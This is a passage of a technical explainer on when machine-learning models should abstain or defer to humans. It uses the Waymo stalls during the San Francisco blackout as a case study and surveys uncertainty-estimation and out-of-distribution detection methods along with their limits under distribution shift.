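On a blurred scan, for instance, the model may be 60% likely to be right and a radiologist 55% likely. Chow's rule with a threshold of 90% would pass the scan to the radiologist, which takes longer and makes an error more likely. A rule that accounts for the radiologist's accuracy would keep the scan with the model, or request a new scan if possible.

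In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) jointly train the model and the decision to defer to a human. Training penalises the model's error on cases the system keeps and the human's error on cases it defers, so the model can specialise in cases that people find hard. The paper also shows that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the penalty for deferring is constant.

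Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier to defer to a human. A classifier with ten labels, for example, gets an eleventh output, "defer". Training rewards the correct label on every example, and also rewards "defer" on examples where the human was right. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best possible rule. Ignoring the cost of consulting the human, that rule is to defer whenever the human is more likely than the classifier to be right.

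The proof assumes that inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. To learn h(x), the developer needs records of human decisions on examples with known answers, and uncovered conditions by definition have few or no such records. The estimate of the human's reliability is therefore as much an extrapolation as the model's confidence. There is still good reason to use people, because a driver who has never seen a particular kind of roadworks usually understands what the cones are for. But that reason is based on general knowledge about people, which the developer has not tested in training.

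The basic version of learning to defer also treats each case separately, so it doesn't account for a queue, which was the main problem in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco blackout

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 began with a fire at a substation. When a Waymo car requests a confirmation check at a dark signal, it waits for a remote agent to answer. Waymo set up these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

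On 9 January, Waymo declined to tell the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the Commission a written account.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area for at least part of the time. The first signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose far above their normal volume, so agents took longer to respond. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for a response. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

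During those eleven hours the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 of these retrievals. The Commission's definition covers stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help.

Waymo gives several reasons not to treat the 1,593 stops as a count of cars stranded at dark signals. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or other people's erratic driving. Waymo also says that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain that the car needed the help it received. And one car could stop several times. SFCTA's summary refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be a count of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

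SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which covers police, fire and emergency department records as well as the agency's own, gives a harsher account. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 PM encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to a fire in Chinatown. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 PM to have that car removed and was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers at 911 called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times in all, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was a second human fallback for cars that the first had failed to move, and it was also overloaded.

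The backlog of requests does not explain every obstruction. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 PM, more than two hours before the surge in requests, had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended service, which stops new trips but doesn't remove cars already on the street.

SFMTA says it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout using city records, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded. The city and Waymo also disagree on some details, such as how often first responders moved stalled cars. The city documented at least four such incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

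Another possible explanation for the stalled cars is that they lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed, as CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports. In its filing, Waymo attributes the problem to the volume of requests and doesn't mention a network failure. Smith raised the possibility of a lost connection shortly after the blackout, but he also suggested that companies may manage an overload of requests badly, which would make delays longer than a shortage of agents alone would. He called both ideas speculation.

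### Why requests arrive together

A hypothetical fleet shows how quickly such a fallback can fail. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every two hours, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The fleet then makes 6.7 requests a minute, which keeps 3.3 agents busy on average. If the requests arrive independently, a staff of ten is generous, because all ten will be busy for only about one request in 400.

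Then the traffic lights go out, and each car needs help every five minutes. The fleet now makes 160 requests a minute, enough to occupy 80 agents. The ten on duty can answer only 20 a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer about once every 40 minutes. It drives for roughly five minutes and stands still for the other 35. At any moment, about 700 cars are standing in the road. Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave about 600 standing.

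These numbers are only illustrative, because Waymo's filing doesn't give the rate of requests during the blackout or the number of agents on duty. They give some context for the 70 agents that Waymo had worldwide two months later. Requests would also take longer to resolve as the streets filled up. Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have had to free the cars in a particular order.

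The calculation for ten agents failed because it treated the requests as independent. Sinha and colleagues make a similar point about a single robot. Developers train a vision model on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but a car on one trip usually meets only one kind. If the model does badly in fog, its errors will come one after another until the fog lifts. The same fog affects every car in the district, so the average abstention rate over a year is a poor guide to how much capacity the fallback needs on the worst afternoon.

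The cost of an abstention, c in Chow's rule, also rises with the queue. On a normal day it might be a few seconds of an agent's time. During the blackout it included a blocked lane and, in one case, a delayed ambulance. People outside the company bore much of this. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that the head of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management complained that her responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. A developer who sets the threshold by the agents' wages alone will make the system abstain too often when the fallback is under most strain.

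### More agents or fewer requests

One remedy is more capacity. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. This capacity would be expensive, because the invented fleet would need 80 agents for an event that might happen once a year and about three on every other day.

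The opposite remedy is to let the cars decide more on their own. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human interference would make the cars safer. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, which gives his view some support. But that total doesn't show how many crossings relied on an agent's confirmation, or how often an agent stopped a car from making a mistake. Without those figures, people outside the company can't tell whether the checks prevented accidents or only caused delays.

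Waymo mostly chose to reduce the requests. Its staff now receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) said that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. This fix is sensible because it gives the car a fact that it couldn't easily work out at one intersection, and it changes the decision for the whole fleet at once. But it works only for blackouts. Waymo has in effect prepared for one condition that its cars had been unsure about, much as it might have done by collecting more data.

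On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars jammed San Francisco again, around a fireworks display that helped draw more than 100,000 people to the city. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" by the end of the show. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* reports that crews towed several cars whose batteries had run down, and that Waymo partly blamed unplanned road closures. Neither account mentions a backlog of requests, so more agents might not have helped. According to ABC7 San Francisco, Lurie's letter also cited reports that the manual override, which lets first responders move a car, did not work as designed.

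Limiting how long a car waits for an answer is a more general protection than fixing each cause of delay. If no answer arrives within, for example, a minute, the car can leave the lane or continue cautiously, whichever is safer. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are designed to pull over if they can't communicate with an agent in time. In the blackout, some of Waymo's cars stayed at the intersection instead. Pulling over isn't always possible, because the kerb may be full or out of reach in a traffic jam, so a company may need to reduce the number of cars in a district before the streets fill up.

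The city wants companies to rehearse such emergencies with its agencies, under requirements that increase with fleet size. These rehearsals don't depend on foreseeing the cause. A developer can simulate every car in a district requesting help in the same ten minutes and count how many end up blocking the road.

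## Estimating the model's uncertainty

Chow's rule depends on p, the probability that the model's answer is right, which the developer has to estimate. The methods that need the least compute take a number from the output of a single network. Others use more compute to measure how much several networks disagree. Most of the methods work reasonably well on familiar inputs, but they all get worse under distribution shift, at different rates and for different reasons.

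### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

If z_k is a classifier's raw score, or logit, for class k, the softmax gives that class the probability:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax confidence, which is the largest of these probabilities, is often too high, and temperature scaling is the usual correction. The developer divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying the softmax. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 94% without scaling and 74% with T = 2, and the predicted class stays the same. The developer chooses the T that gives the highest overall probability to the correct labels of examples held out of training.

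This assumes that the model will be as overconfident in deployment as it was on the held-out examples. Suppose 74% is accurate for those logits on clear days. In fog, the model might be right only 40% of the time when it produces the same logits, and temperature scaling would still give 74%.

Temperature scaling also does little to improve the choice of which inputs to hand over. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the logits. A larger gap gives a higher confidence whatever T is, so the inputs stay in the same order. With three or more classes, the order can change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example in which one input has logits of (−2, −3, −3) and another has (0, −0.1, −3). The first input has the higher confidence at T = 1 (58% against 51%) but the lower confidence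 at T = 3 (41% against 43%). Such swaps happen only when the logits are closely matched, so they are rare. Temperature scaling can put the threshold in Chow's rule in the right place for familiar data, but a system that abstains on its least confident 5% of inputs will still abstain on nearly the same ones.

### Bayesian averaging and Monte Carlo dropout

Many different settings of a network's weights, θ, fit the same training data D. A Bayesian prediction averages over all of them and gives each setting a weight equal to its probability given the data:

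p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods sample a limited number of weight settings and average their predictions. Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and fits a bell curve around its weights, which is narrow in directions where a small change would make the fit much worse. Even this can be computationally demanding. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) applied it only to the last layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and used a cruder version on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, because computing resources were limited.

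Monte Carlo dropout is much easier to add. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times and average the outputs. Each pass uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the outputs measures the uncertainty.

The weak point is that the passes are all variations on one trained network, so if that network has learned to ignore something important, they will mostly ignore it too. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists correlated sub-networks and underestimated uncertainty on OOD inputs among the drawbacks.

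### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The prediction is the average of their outputs:

p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y|x)

The networks learn different solutions. These must give similar answers where the training data are plentiful but can differ elsewhere, so the networks' predictions tend to disagree more under conditions the data don't cover.

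Ensemble members are not guaranteed to differ, though. If every construction zone in the training data has orange cones, all five members may learn to rely on the colour orange and may treat a lane closed by white barriers as open. Ensembles also don't help with label shift. Five copies of the clinic's scan model would agree in the screening programme and be equally overconfident.

### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

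The entropy of a prediction, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and ln 2, or 0.693 nats, when two classes have half each. The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Suppose the members estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian and not a post.

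| Members' estimates | Mean | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Four 0.99, one 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.453 |
| All 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When all the members give 0.5, a better camera would help more than further training data. When they split between 0.99 and 0.01, collecting more examples like this one would help. A single network's output of 0.5 doesn't show which case applies. If every member gives 0.99 but the object is a post, both parts of the entropy are close to zero, so nothing triggers the fallback.

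Total uncertainty is usually the better guide for deciding whether to abstain, because Chow's rule depends only on the chance of an error, not its source. Disagreement is more useful afterwards, for deciding which data to buy. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which ensembles separated the two parts of the total better than Monte Carlo dropout and two other approximate Bayesian methods.

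### Networks that need only one pass

Running a network repeatedly is too slow for some systems. Distance-aware models are designed to give a useful uncertainty score in one pass by lowering their confidence as inputs get further from the training data.

The main obstacle is feature collapse, as Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, and tends to discard information it doesn't need to separate the training classes. If a detector can tell cars from pedestrians by their proportions alone, it may give a horse almost the same features as a car. No score computed from those features can reveal that the horse is unfamiliar.

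SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, tackles this in two steps. The first keeps distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs:

c1 · ‖x1 − x2‖ ≤ ‖f(x1) − f(x2)‖ ≤ c2 · ‖x1 − x2‖

Here f(x) is the list of features, and c1 and c2 are positive constants. The lower bound prevents the network from mapping different inputs to the same features. SNGP enforces the bounds by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input. If the correction stretches distances by at most a factor a, where a is below 1, the block changes distances by a factor between 1 − a and 1 + a. The second step replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples.

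SNGP depends on a measure of distance between inputs that reflects the differences that matter. The usual measure adds up the squared differences between pixels. By that measure, shifting a photograph slightly to the left can be a bigger change than adding a distant pedestrian. Postels and colleagues found no clear link between how tightly such methods control distances and how well they detect OOD inputs, and they suspect the choice of distance is the reason.

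An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence, e_k, for each of K classes, where e_k is zero or more. If S is the sum of all the e_k plus K, the probability of class k is (e_k + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S. With two classes and no evidence for either, both probabilities are 50% and the uncertainty is 1. With 99 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still 50% but the uncertainty is 0.01. A single network's output can therefore distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence, which otherwise requires an ensemble.

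But training labels don't specify anything beyond the correct class, including how much evidence the network should output. That amount therefore depends on the developer's choice of loss function and, far from the training data, on how the network happens to extrapolate. *Evidential Transformation Network* proposes converting pretrained models into evidential ones, which would reduce the compute needed but would not provide labels for the amount of evidence.

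### Comparing the costs

| Method | Training | Networks stored | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | One network | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | One network, then one fitted number | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with dropout | 1 | Often 20 to 128 |
| Ensemble of five | Five networks | 5 | 5 |
| SNGP | One network with a modified design | 1 | 1 |
| Evidential network | One network with a modified loss | 1 | 1 |

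If a network takes 20 milliseconds per image and a car processes ten images a second, running five networks one after another uses all 100 milliseconds available for each image. Twenty dropout passes take 400 milliseconds. Parallel hardware can shorten these times, but it costs more and uses more power.

Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), proposes building an ensemble from snapshots saved while training one network. This takes less compute than training several networks, but because the snapshots come from a single training run, they cover fewer solutions than networks trained from separate starting points.

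### Calibration as images get worse

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of these methods under shift that they knew of. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on copies of the test images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. The correct labels stayed the same, so this was covariate shift. They compared plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, ensembles of ten, and last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference. They measured calibration mainly by the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

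The methods were about equally well calibrated on clean or slightly distorted images. As the distortion grew, all of them became less accurate and less well calibrated. Temperature scaling still beat plain softmax on images, but dropout generally did better, and ensembles did best. Snoek and Nado wrote in a 2020 summary, also titled *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, that the models were becoming "confidently wrong".

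Ensembles also performed best on text and on most of the tests with online advertising data. The advertising tests used 37 million examples, with shift created by replacing a share of the category values at random. On this data, temperature scaling gave less accurate probabilities than no correction, and dropout outperformed ensembles once more than 60% of the values had been replaced.

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles perform better simply because they are bigger. They doubled the number of filters in single networks, and neither accuracy nor calibration improved under medium or strong distortion. Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from the first five members, although going up to 50 still helped.

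The results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were misleading. Variational inference did best there under shift, but the researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet. Methods that put uncertainty only in the last layer are fast, but they did worse than the plain network on distorted images.

These networks are small by current standards, and the distortions are artificial. Blur changes a whole image but leaves its subject recognisable, whereas a condition the data doesn't cover may produce a sharp picture of something new. The evidence is strong for the limited question of what happens when a camera degrades, since the researchers tested 80 combinations on each image dataset.

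### Why confidence can stay high far from the data

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) show mathematically why a classifier's confidence may not fall on unfamiliar inputs. Their proof covers classifiers built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

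Suppose one feature of the input, such as a blood-test result, keeps growing. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually stays in one, where each logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the highest logit and the others then widens without limit, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%. With two classes and logits of 2x and x, the confidence is 73% at x = 1, 99.3% at x = 5 and 99.995% at x = 10. If a clerk enters a result in the wrong units, the model could therefore give a diagnosis with nearly 100% confidence.

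The proof extends to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Ulmer and Cinà show that the confidence of the average prediction, its entropy, the variance between members and the disagreement term all level off at fixed values as the input becomes more extreme. The proof assumes that only one feature grows and that, in the final region, every logit responds to every feature. In one of their synthetic examples with two features, about 6% of the plotted points violated the second assumption.

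A fixed value can still be high. If half of an ensemble's members become certain of one class and half of another, their disagreement levels off near its maximum and the system will abstain. Ulmer and Cinà accept that a sufficiently diverse ensemble could succeed in this way, but the theorem rules out any general guarantee that uncertainty increases with distance from the training data.

The result matters most for records such as laboratory values, which can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Camera pixels have a maximum brightness, so photographs can't move arbitrarily far from the training data, as the proof requires. A model's overconfidence on photographs therefore needs further explanation, and feature collapse may be part of it. Ulmer and Cinà also left open whether the proof covers GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU that many language models use.

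### Driving from midday into dusk

Postels and colleagues tested one-pass methods on a more realistic shift. They used a driving simulator to record 128 sequences in four towns at midday and trained networks to label every pixel as road, building, pedestrian and so on. Then they lowered the sun in steps until it was five degrees below the horizon.

Each method's score measures how well its uncertainty ranked the images by the model's accuracy on them. A score of 100 is a perfect ranking, zero is no better than random, and a negative score means that the model tends to be more confident where it is less accurate. MIR, one of the methods, is a one-pass alternative to SNGP. It trains the network to reconstruct the image from its features, so that the features keep the image's details, and treats rare features as a sign of uncertainty.

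| Method | Ordering score as the sun sets |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 25.9 |
| SNGP | 66.7 |
| MIR | 72.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.2 |

The methods had similar accuracy at midday, so the difference between them is in their uncertainty scores. With the sun below the horizon, all the networks tended to label the whole sky as a building, and the softmax model was the most confident in this label. The one-pass methods clearly improve on softmax with about the same compute, but they are still much worse than dropout. Postels and colleagues left ensembles out of this test because storing several large networks takes too much memory.

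Their image-classification tests suggest that the 2019 ranking isn't settled. Dropout scored 48.4 on rotated pictures of clothing, where ensembles scored 24.3, and 65.5 on noisy CIFAR-10 images, where ensembles scored 60.6. On noisy photographs of house numbers, plain softmax scored 84.2, about as good as any other method.

The driving test also averages the uncertainty over a whole image. That is a sensible way to detect that it is getting dark, but a pedestrian who fills a few hundred pixels hardly affects the average, so a high score on this test does not show that the system would have slowed down for the woman in Tempe.

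### Abstention under stronger shift

Rabanser and Papernot measure how well a model chooses when to abstain. At each answer rate (the share of inputs the model answers), they compare its accuracy on those inputs with the best it could achieve if its score ranked every correct answer above every error. If a model gets 80% of all inputs right, a perfect ranking would let it answer 80% of them without a mistake. If its actual accuracy at that answer rate is 90%, the gap is ten percentage points.

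They measured the gap on CIFAR-10 images with increasing corruption and on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital. Averaged over five training runs, the gap grew as the corruption got stronger and was also substantial at the new hospital. They conclude that abstention no longer picks out the easy inputs under these shifts.

This claim is a little stronger than the measurement supports, because the gap can grow when a model makes more errors, even if the score is no worse at ordering inputs. For example, if the score is completely random and the system answers 70% of its inputs, the gap is five points when the model is right 95% of the time and 30 points when it is right 70% of the time. The practical warning still stands, because the user is exposed to the errors that get through, whichever part of the system causes them.

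On clean images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most. These results are consistent with the algebra, since averaging several networks can change how inputs are ranked by confidence, while temperature scaling only divides the logits by one number, which mostly preserves the ranking.

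### Large pretrained models

Developers now often adapt a large pretrained model to their task, but there is much less evidence about uncertainty estimates under shift for these models. Rabanser and Papernot ran their main experiments on synthetic data and image benchmarks, and left large pretrained models mostly to future work. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for comparing uncertainty methods. It does not focus on Gaussian processes because they are hard to scale to larger models, which is a reason for caution about SNGP.

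Few developers can afford to pretrain five large models, so they often share most of the network between ensemble members. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) evaluates this kind of ensemble on models pretrained for satellite and other geographic data. It keeps the pretrained model fixed and trains five small linear classifiers on the model's features, each with a different random seed, so the large model runs only once per input.

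There are good reasons to doubt this shortcut. If the pretrained model gives an unfamiliar scene the features of a familiar one, all five classifiers receive the same misleading input. A linear classifier trained on fixed features also normally has essentially one best solution, so all five runs move toward it, whereas five full networks can reach different solutions. The classifiers' disagreement may then mostly reflect where each run stopped. The poor results of last-layer methods in 2019 are further evidence against the shortcut, although those networks were much smaller.

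Recent reviews still favour ensembles. *VOLTA* rates them clearly better than Monte Carlo dropout on OOD inputs, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that the benefit diminishes beyond five members. The survey also concludes that corrections such as temperature scaling improve calibration only on familiar data and degrade under shift. These judgements rest partly on the same older experiments, so they do not independently confirm the findings for the largest models.

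The finding about temperature scaling is the most likely to hold for models of other sizes, because it results from fitting the correction to familiar data, not from the size of the model. Ensembles of separately trained models remain the best default when a developer has the resources to train them. The ranking of dropout, SNGP and evidential networks varies so much by task that a developer would need to test them on their own data to choose between them.

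### When an imperfect score still helps

Supporters of abstention can reply that a score doesn't need to be reliable to be worth having. This is true under a condition that is easy to state. Let r be the model's error rate if it answers everything, A the answer rate, R the selective risk and q the error rate the model would have had on the inputs it hands over. Then:

r = A × R + (1 − A) × q

Since r is a weighted average of R and q, the selective risk R is below r exactly when q is above r. The score therefore only has to pick out inputs on which the model does worse than usual. In the simulated dusk, even softmax scored above zero, so abstaining on its least confident images would have lowered the selective risk on average across thresholds. For the whole system to make fewer errors, the fallback's error rate on the inputs it receives must also be below q.

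Abstention can reduce a model's risk and still leave it far too high. Suppose fog raises a model's error rate from 2% to 20%, and the model abstains on 10% of inputs and would have got 40% of those wrong. Out of 10,000 inputs, abstention removes 400 of the 2,000 errors. The other 1,600 are among the 9,000 inputs the model answers, so the selective risk is 17.8%, which is below 20% but still nearly nine times the error rate in clear weather. A model trained on enough fog might have come much closer to 2%.

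The benefit also depends on what the developer would have done without the score. If the cars were going to drive in fog anyway, the score prevents 400 errors. If the developer would otherwise have kept them parked, but sends them out because it trusts the score, using the score adds 1,600 errors.

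## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector estimates whether an input resembles the training data, not whether the model's answer is right. It relies on the assumption that the model is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, which is often true but can fail in both directions. A stop sign half covered in snow may look like nothing in the training images, yet the classifier may still read it correctly from its shape. The badly learned sign in the European car resembles the training data, but the classifier misreads it. A perfect OOD detector would flag the snowy sign and pass the other one, when an abstaining system should do the opposite.

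Researchers test detectors on a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs, usually with two measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a score marking it as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 tends to rank familiar inputs as more unusual than OOD ones. The miss rate, which is the measure behind ODIN's 4.3%, is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through.

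### Scores computed from a classifier

Post-hoc detectors add a score to a classifier after training and leave its weights alone. The simplest is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability, which treats a low value of max p_k as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The energy score uses the logits z_k directly:

E(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

Inputs with lower energy are treated as more familiar. Suppose one image produces logits of (10, 2, 1) and another (4, −4, −5). The gaps between the logits are the same, so both images have a softmax confidence of 0.9995. Their energies are about −10 and −4. If most training images have energies near −10, an energy threshold of −6 would flag only the second image, whereas no threshold on softmax confidence could separate the two.

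The energy equals ln(max p_k) minus the largest logit, so it adds information about the overall level of the logits to the softmax score. A low level may mean that the network detected few of the patterns it learned in training. But the usual training loss, like the softmax, depends only on the gaps between logits, so the level is a by-product of training and is not guaranteed to be lower for unfamiliar inputs.

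Other detectors measure distances between the features f(x) in the network's last layer before the output. The Mahalanobis distance compares them with the average features μ_c of each class:

M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance of the training features around their class averages, so the formula measures distance relative to how much the features usually vary. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, moving two units from the average along the first gives a score of 1, while the same move along the second gives 16.

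The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training example, x_(k):

d_k(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x_(k))‖

It makes no assumption about the shape of each class but has to keep a store of training features to search.

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better formula will not fix these scores. A classifier is trained only to separate the classes in its training data. A distance in feature space therefore measures whether the features are unusual, and a softmax or energy score measures how uncertain the choice of label is. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

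In one experiment, a network was trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then shown images of dogs. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. This is an example of feature collapse, since training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats.

They also estimated how much of the problem a better score could solve. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and OOD inputs, although a real detector never has the OOD features to train on. Even with the largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet. They call the shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because the classifier was linear and used only the final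 features. A more flexible classifier, or one with access to earlier layers, might do better.

In a second experiment, keeping only the features most useful for detecting a particular OOD dataset raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the features that helped most with one dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't choose the right ones.

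Some of these examples are stronger evidence against novelty detection than against abstention. In one, a language model was trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and more than 95% of examples from a different dataset, SNLI, were classified as familiar. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so the model may have been right to answer. In the dog example, by contrast, the classifier has no dog label, so it gets every dog wrong. A missed detection always leads to a wrong answer when the input belongs to a new class, but not always when it is an unusual example of a known class.

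Li and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles, saying that disagreement between models shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Their demonstration uses a linear layer on fixed features, so it is stronger evidence against low-compute last-layer methods than against ensembles of separately trained networks.

Two papers from 2026 take up the argument, and neither disputes its main point. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that a faulty test can exaggerate the problem. A detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326 because the supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, was in the training data. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. Yet across 19 corrected settings, a classifier given labelled examples separated the out-of-distribution inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples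 matched it. This fits the claim that the information is often present but the detector can't locate it.

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested a model that classifies recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. They simulated equipment faults and processing mistakes, such as swapped electrodes or the wrong sampling rate. Softmax, energy and two related scores were mostly close to chance at detecting the altered recordings.

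### Why density models can prefer unfamiliar inputs

A density model learns the distribution of the inputs, p(x), without using labels, and the detector flags inputs with a low density. This method has a serious problem, even though it seems to answer Li and colleagues' objection directly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

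An input can have a high density under a model of the training data and still be unlike that data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the density would be highest where every number is zero, about e^1536 times higher than at a typical draw. Yet a draw would almost never land near that point, because its squared values add up to about 3,072. Something similar happens with smooth, low-contrast images. Each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so a model gives the whole image a high density even if the training set contains nothing like it.

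The effect is most extreme in the brain recordings. When Bomatter and Gouk removed all frequencies above 15 Hz, the AUROC of the density score was 0.016, meaning that the model assigned a higher likelihood to the smoothed recording than to an untouched one in more than 98% of comparisons.

Li and colleagues add that the density on its own is the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD depend on a ratio:

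odds(OOD | x) = prior odds × p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)

A density model estimates only the denominator of the ratio. Densities also depend on how the developer encodes the data. Storing brightness on a logarithmic scale can change which of two images has the higher density, but it doesn't change each image's ratio.

One response is to flag inputs whose density is unusually high or low. The typicality score does this by computing |−ln p(x) − H|, where H is the average of −ln p(x) over familiar inputs. On the smoothed recordings, it raised the AUROC from 0.016 to 0.975. But it discards whether the density was high or low, which is sometimes informative. When Bomatter and Gouk shuffled all the electrodes, the plain density score had an AUROC of 0.823 and typicality only 0.726.

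Another approach, Signal in the Noise, runs a generative model backwards to turn each input into noise. Inputs like the training data should become random noise, so any remaining structure suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The method had the best AUROC in all 15 conditions on the main dataset, with scores from 0.604 for a mild filter to 0.998 for a change of reference electrode. Bomatter and Gouk helped develop it, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

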